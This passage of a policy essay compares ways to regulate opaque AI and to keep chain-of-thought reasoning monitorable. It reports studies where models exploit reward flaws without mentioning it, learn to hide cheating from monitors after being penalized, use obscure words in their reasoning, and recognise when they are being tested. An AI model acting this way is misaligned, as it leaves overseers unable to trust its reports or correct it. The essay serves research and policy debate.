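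Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* states that the postponement covers the first three sections of the act's chapter on high-risk systems. A different chapter gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision based on a high-risk system's output seriously affects them. This right formally began in August 2026. But the test for whether a system is high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so it is unclear whether the rejected applicant could use the right before December 2027.

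Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have had separate duties. They must document how they trained and tested a model and show the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The amending law also gave that office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A developer can meet these duties by documenting how it made the model, even if nobody understands how the model works.

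### American bills about what AI can do

US lawmakers have concentrated on dangerous abilities. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would prohibit AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. It would also prohibit any system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics, defined as traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe five of them:

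- automating AI research or greatly accelerating it
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

All five traits concern what a system can do. A system that sped up AI research would be illegal even if people could follow every step of its work, while an opaque system with none of the traits would be allowed. The ban on deceiving humans might still create a demand for legibility. A test can catch a system deceiving people, but a system that passes may be able to deceive and not have tried. To show that it cannot deceive anyone, a developer would probably need to examine how it reaches its outputs.

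The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would resemble the FAA in requiring developers to file plans before building an advanced system and to get its approval before releasing one. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would stop until the department had staff and rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, proposes a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

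*Reason* objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The bill's sponsors wrote in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is almost exactly the first trait on the list. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, supports the plan to create one. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

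An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, comes closer to a documentation rule. The bill, introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over details of a model's training and architecture before anyone could deploy it. The text on congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. Neither bill has become law.

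An older US law affects opaque models more directly. Since the 1970s, lenders have had to give rejected applicants specific reasons. A bank may use a neural network only if it can state what counted against the applicant.

### Interpretable models where the stakes are high

A bank can try to satisfy such a rule with a second program that estimates why the first one rejected an applicant. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected to this practice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). The second program cannot match the first in every case, because then it could replace it. If it matches 90 percent of decisions, it is wrong about the other 10 percent, and applicants cannot tell which group they are in.

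Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would be arrested again. It could draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and the company kept its formula secret. On records from one Florida county, a model this short was about as accurate:

```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male              then predict arrest
else if age is 21-23 and 2-3 prior offenses  then predict arrest
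else if more than 3 prior offenses           then predict arrest
else                                         predict no arrest
```

A defendant could apply these rules by hand, find a wrong birth date in the file, or argue that courts should not consider sex.

Rudin proposed a possible mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Like the Ada requirement, the stronger version fixes the design and allows exceptions. It also has a familiar weakness, since the seller who wants the exception would be the one searching for an interpretable alternative and would have little reason to search hard.

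The argument works best for tables of facts such as ages and prior offenses, where simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. No model that simple can write software. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make small language models easier to follow by setting nearly all their weights to zero. They could then pick out the few connections that did a simple job, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. But they estimated that these models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability.

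A readable model may not help people supervise it either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see a simple formula were better at predicting the model's answers but worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had more to take in.

### Keeping written reasoning readable

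For language models, researchers have proposed something less demanding. The most capable models usually write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that these steps offer an unusual chance to catch a model planning something harmful, and that developers could easily lose it. The group, which included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked developers to measure how useful the steps are for oversight, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

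The notes are informative because a model can do only limited calculation between one word and the next. On a long task, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with scratch paper. A second AI model, called a monitor, can read the notes and flag suspicious ones.

Suppose an AI system maintains the altitude callout and adds the 600-foot rule. Its notes might list rough air as the reason, which a trace link to R12 would omit. A reviewer who read the notes could point out the danger of a second approach before the code flew.

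Developers also have a reason to move away from words. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits of information, while the lists of numbers inside a model have room for far more:

```
One word from 100,000:        log2(100,000)  =  about 17 bits
A list of 4,096 numbers,
each stored in 16 bits:       4,096 x 16     =  65,536 bits
```

A model that passed such lists back to itself, instead of words, might think faster or better, but nobody could read its reasoning directly. Hao and colleagues at Meta built a small model of this kind in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). A rule requiring readable reasoning would therefore prohibit some designs, even if lawmakers wrote it as a rule about evidence.

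### Proof against a specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) would let the AI system itself be as opaque as its developer liked, but asks for three things around it: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to that model. For the network that steers an aircraft down the runway, the specification might be that the wheels stay on the pavement.

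The world model would be much harder to write. It would have to cover tires, wind, brakes and every image the cameras might produce, and nobody can define that range of images. Andrew Dickson (2024) made a more general objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that people cannot model the physical world accurately enough for proofs to give strong guarantees about it. Dalrymple and colleagues had partly allowed for this, since a world model can be deliberately pessimistic and a proof can put an upper limit on the chance of harm instead of ruling harm out.

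AI has since made proofs much easier to write, though this helps mainly when the software's environment is simple. Engineers can state exactly the rule that a program must never read another customer's file, because it concerns only the computer. But a rule that a chatbot must not harm its users depends on people, and no one has a mathematical model of people that a regulator could trust.

The laws and proposals differ most in who would do the checking:

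| | What it links | Who checks | What happens on failure | Design or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The system to records of its design, data, tests and use | Mostly the developer | Fines or removal from the market | Mostly evidence |
| Sanders–Casar bill | The system's abilities to a list of banned traits | A new federal department | No approval; prison or closure | Limits abilities instead |
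| Rudin's mandate | Each decision to rules a person can read | Anyone affected | Nobody may deploy the black box | Design |
| Readable reasoning | Each action to the words written before it | Monitors, and people who read what they flag | The developer decides | Evidence, but excludes some designs |
| Proof | Behavior to a specification | A proof checker; people judge the world model | The system has no guarantee to show | Evidence |

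### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

Requiring readable reasoning is the proposal that best fits current language models, but it assumes that the written reasoning is related to how the model reaches its answer. Aviation has a similar problem with compilers, which developers of Level A software address by examining samples of the compiler's output. This works because a compiler translates source code into object code by fixed rules.

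A language model has no such rules to study. The same network writes the notes and the answer, and it can carry information from one to the other without putting it into words. The answer may follow from the notes, as a program follows from its source code, or the notes may be like a programmer's comment, which can be wrong without affecting the program.

To test whether a model relies on its written reasoning, Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake and checked whether the answer changed. The answer changed often on some tasks but hardly ever on others, which suggests that in the latter cases the model had settled on its answer without the written reasoning.

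Another way is to plant a hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored answer A. If a model switched to A, the hint had presumably influenced it, and its notes should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's notes did so only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time. The researchers also trained a model in settings where it could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw. It learned to do this almost every time, but in most of the settings it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

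Sometimes researchers can look inside the network directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. It gave this explanation afterward, not in a chain of thought, but the example shows how convincing a false account can be. The researchers got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the method could not yet serve as a routine check.

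These results may be too pessimistic about dangerous behavior. A model can follow a professor's opinion without writing any notes, but it can't easily carry out a plan to sabotage a large program that way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint experiment with clues that took work to use, and reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the models' notes then almost always revealed the clue. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor caught about 95 percent of certain kinds of cheating on programming tasks when it could read the model's notes, and about 60 percent when it saw only the model's actions.

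In the same study, researchers penalized a model during training for notes that revealed cheating. The model cheated less at first, but it also learned to cheat without mentioning it, which left the monitor little to detect. If developers train a model to write innocent-looking notes, they can't rely on those notes to show what the model does.

Later measurements were more encouraging. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that ordinary training at the scale then in use did not seem to make reasoning much harder to monitor. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) asked models to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as working through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed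 such instructions less than 3 percent of the time in its reasoning, compared with about 62 percent in its final answers. A model that can't control its written reasoning will find it hard to hide a plan there. But developers have replaced most of the models in these experiments, and the newer ones may have more control over their reasoning.

Words can also lose their ordinary meaning. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) quotes notes in which OpenAI's o3 used words such as "watchers" and "marinade" in ways that are hard to interpret. This is like finding the callout's threshold renamed K7, with no programmer who knows what K7 stood for.

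None of these tests has a pass mark, which is a problem for regulators. MC/DC is defined exactly, so two engineers with the same program and the same tests should agree on whether it is satisfied. But two laboratories that measured the same model's faithfulness with different hints could get very different percentages, and neither would know what percentage was safe.

A good score would still leave a lot of work for people. Suppose a company's models carry out a million tasks a day, 100 of which involve sabotage, and a monitor catches 95 percent of these while wrongly flagging one harmless task in 1,000:

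```
Real cases flagged:       100 x 0.95         =     95
Harmless tasks flagged:   999,900 x 0.001    =  about 1,000
```

Reviewers would have to read about 1,095 sets of notes a day to find 95 real cases, and five would get past them.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outsiders can do little of this checking on their own, partly because companies often show customers only a summary of a model's chain of thought. METR had better access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Several developers gave it raw chains of thought, though they also approved which confidential information it could disclose. The report assessed whether AI systems working inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running copies of themselves without anyone's knowledge.

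METR also reviews companies' own arguments that their models are safe. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed a February version and a March version, then published both reviews with a list of the differences. METR (2026) did much the same for a section on the risks of automated AI research. Readers can therefore see how METR's judgment changed as Anthropic revised its argument, although the evidence behind it stays confidential.

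In the fall of 2026 two companies went further with outside evaluation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI had let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that set the scope of each group's work. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

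Like aviation's designees, these evaluators are present while the work goes on. The differences are mostly about money and power:

| | Designee at a manufacturer | METR staff at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays them | Usually the manufacturer | METR, which takes no payment for its assessments |
| Where their authority comes from | The FAA | An agreement with Anthropic |
| What they judge against | DO-178's objectives | No fixed standard |
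| Who sees their findings | The manufacturer and the FAA | The public, apart from redactions |
| Effect of a bad finding | The aircraft may not get its certificate | Bad publicity, and whatever Anthropic decides to do |

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR does not take pay from companies, which removes the most obvious objection to designees. But companies still provide the access and computing that the assessments need. An evaluator who publishes harsh reports might be offered a narrower agreement next time, and competing companies that refuse access altogether face no penalty.

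Embedded evaluators also lack the regulatory backing that makes bank examiners effective. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can restrict what a bank does. Embedded evaluators can tell the public that a model's reasoning has become unreadable, but the announced arrangements do not let them stop its release. Their reports may still be useful preparation for a law. If several evaluators worked on the same models and published their methods, they could find out which measurements agree.

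### The argument over a mandate

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out a case for acting now based on competition. If models that reason in words turn out to be slower or less capable than models that reason in numbers, each company has a reason to switch, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. The report's options range from voluntary commitments to law and international agreement. Complying with a rule would be easiest while leading models still reason in words, and far harder after companies had rebuilt their products around something else.

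This is the same market failure that might justify MC/DC. Casar made a simpler version of the argument for his own bill, telling reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who supported the bill's ban, though they were concerned about superintelligence rather than readable reasoning.

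Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best argument for waiting in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He considers it unacceptable for humanity to be ignorant of how very powerful AI works, and wants far more research on it. But he argued that interpretability methods were too immature to mandate, because nobody could yet specify what a law should require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use such methods. He has an interest in the outcome because his company would have to obey any mandate, but the lack of an agreed test for faithful reasoning and the EU's delay both support his argument.

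Aviation's history suggests a partial answer. DO-178A called for structural tests without defining them, and measurable coverage came only with DO-178B. An early rule could similarly require developers to measure and publish how readable their models' reasoning is, and regulators could set a passing score later. This is close to the disclosure Amodei favors, except that a regulator would choose the measurements. A company could still switch to models that reason in numbers, but the public would find out.

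A stricter rule that punished companies for alarming notes could make models less legible. Companies would be under pressure to train models not to write such notes, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that the bad behavior would remain. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by penalizing companies for training models on the content of their notes, rather than for the content itself. Inspectors would then need access to training records, which an embedded evaluator might have but an ordinary regulator would have to demand.

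Others doubt that legibility is the right goal. Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have long prescribed drugs without knowing how they work, relying on trials that show the drugs are effective. He wanted regulators to insist on evidence of accuracy and to be wary of putting explanations first. His argument is persuasive for a program that reads X-rays, because a hospital can compare the program's answers with what doctors later find.

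But unlike a drug, a language model may be able to tell whether it is in a trial. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test could pass every trial of the kind London has in mind, and its written reasoning might be the only place where the difference appears.
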